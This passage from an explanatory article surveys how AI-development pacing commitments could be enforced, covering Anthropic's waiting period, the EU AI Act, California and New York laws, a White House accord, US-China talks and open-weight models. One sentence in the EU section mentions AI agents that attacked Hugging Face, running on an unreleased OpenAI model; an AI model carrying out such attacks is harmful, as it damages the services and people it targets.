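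Some commitments would be hard to check even with full access. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. An evaluator could look up the dates, but would have to judge whether each project was about safety or capability, and many are about both.

### What governments can enforce

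In the two-developer game, the inspector needs a penalty as well as a way of catching racers. Few existing measures provide both.

The European Union comes closest to having the power to slow or stop AI development. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots and agents run on. It can demand documents, test a model, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion might accept a €1.5 billion fine to beat its competitors, but losing its European customers would be harder to accept. However, the Commission can't order a company in California to stop training a model that it hasn't offered in Europe,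 and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

American states have mostly required disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, including how they use outside assessors, but as passed in 2025 it doesn't require them to hire any. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for these companies. thezvi says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy this law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

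The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". An honest auditor could make racing easier to detect. But the accord has no legal force, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment rather than a fine.

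Competition law may hinder a slowdown. Authorities normally punish rivals that agree to limit what they produce, and they could view an agreement to develop AI more slowly the same way. Amodei therefore wants the American government to exempt such agreements. He also proposes a law that would let a regulator block the release of dangerous models, and Tech Trenches reports that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next. Such a law could provide the missing penalty, but it is still a proposal.

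In September Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. They did not agree to limit development, and Amodei considers a worldwide agreement to pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. The talks could still help if both countries are willing to pause but neither trusts the other to do so. Better communication alone would not persuade a country that would rather race whatever the other did.

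The United Nations has even less power to compel a company or country to pause. In 2025, the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI to summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. The panel's first report can help governments agree on the size of the danger, which affects whether they want to pause.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing the strengths of its connections, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Users can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't recall the copies. The best open-weight models, many of them from China, trail the best closed ones by months.

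Open-weight models limit how much time one developer can gain by withholding a model. Suppose a company builds a model with a dangerous ability in January, and open-weight models will have the same ability nine months later. If the company withholds its model for six weeks, the public gets six weeks to prepare. If it withholds the model for two years, the public gets only nine months, because by October anyone can download a similar one.

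The lag might change if the leaders slowed down. Developers that are behind can learn from published research, and some train their models on the outputs of better ones, a practice called distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation and tighter controls on chips for China. A pause by the leaders would slow other developers to the extent that they depend on the leaders, but any that can improve without that help would use the pause to catch up.

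Self-play could make open-weight developers less dependent on closed models. Absolute Zero and R-Zero improved freely available models without access to a closed one. Those experiments were too small to show that open-weight developers could reach the frontier alone, but a method that needs no human data is easier to copy than one that needs a large, expensive collection of it.

A ban on open-weight models would also sacrifice their benefits. Outside researchers can study these models closely, and they make it harder for a few companies or governments to keep powerful AI to themselves. A rule could instead require models above some level of ability to be tested before publication. Publication is much easier to observe than a private training run, so breaches would be easy to detect. But people would already have downloaded the model by then, and although a fine could deter future breaches,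 it could not remove those copies.
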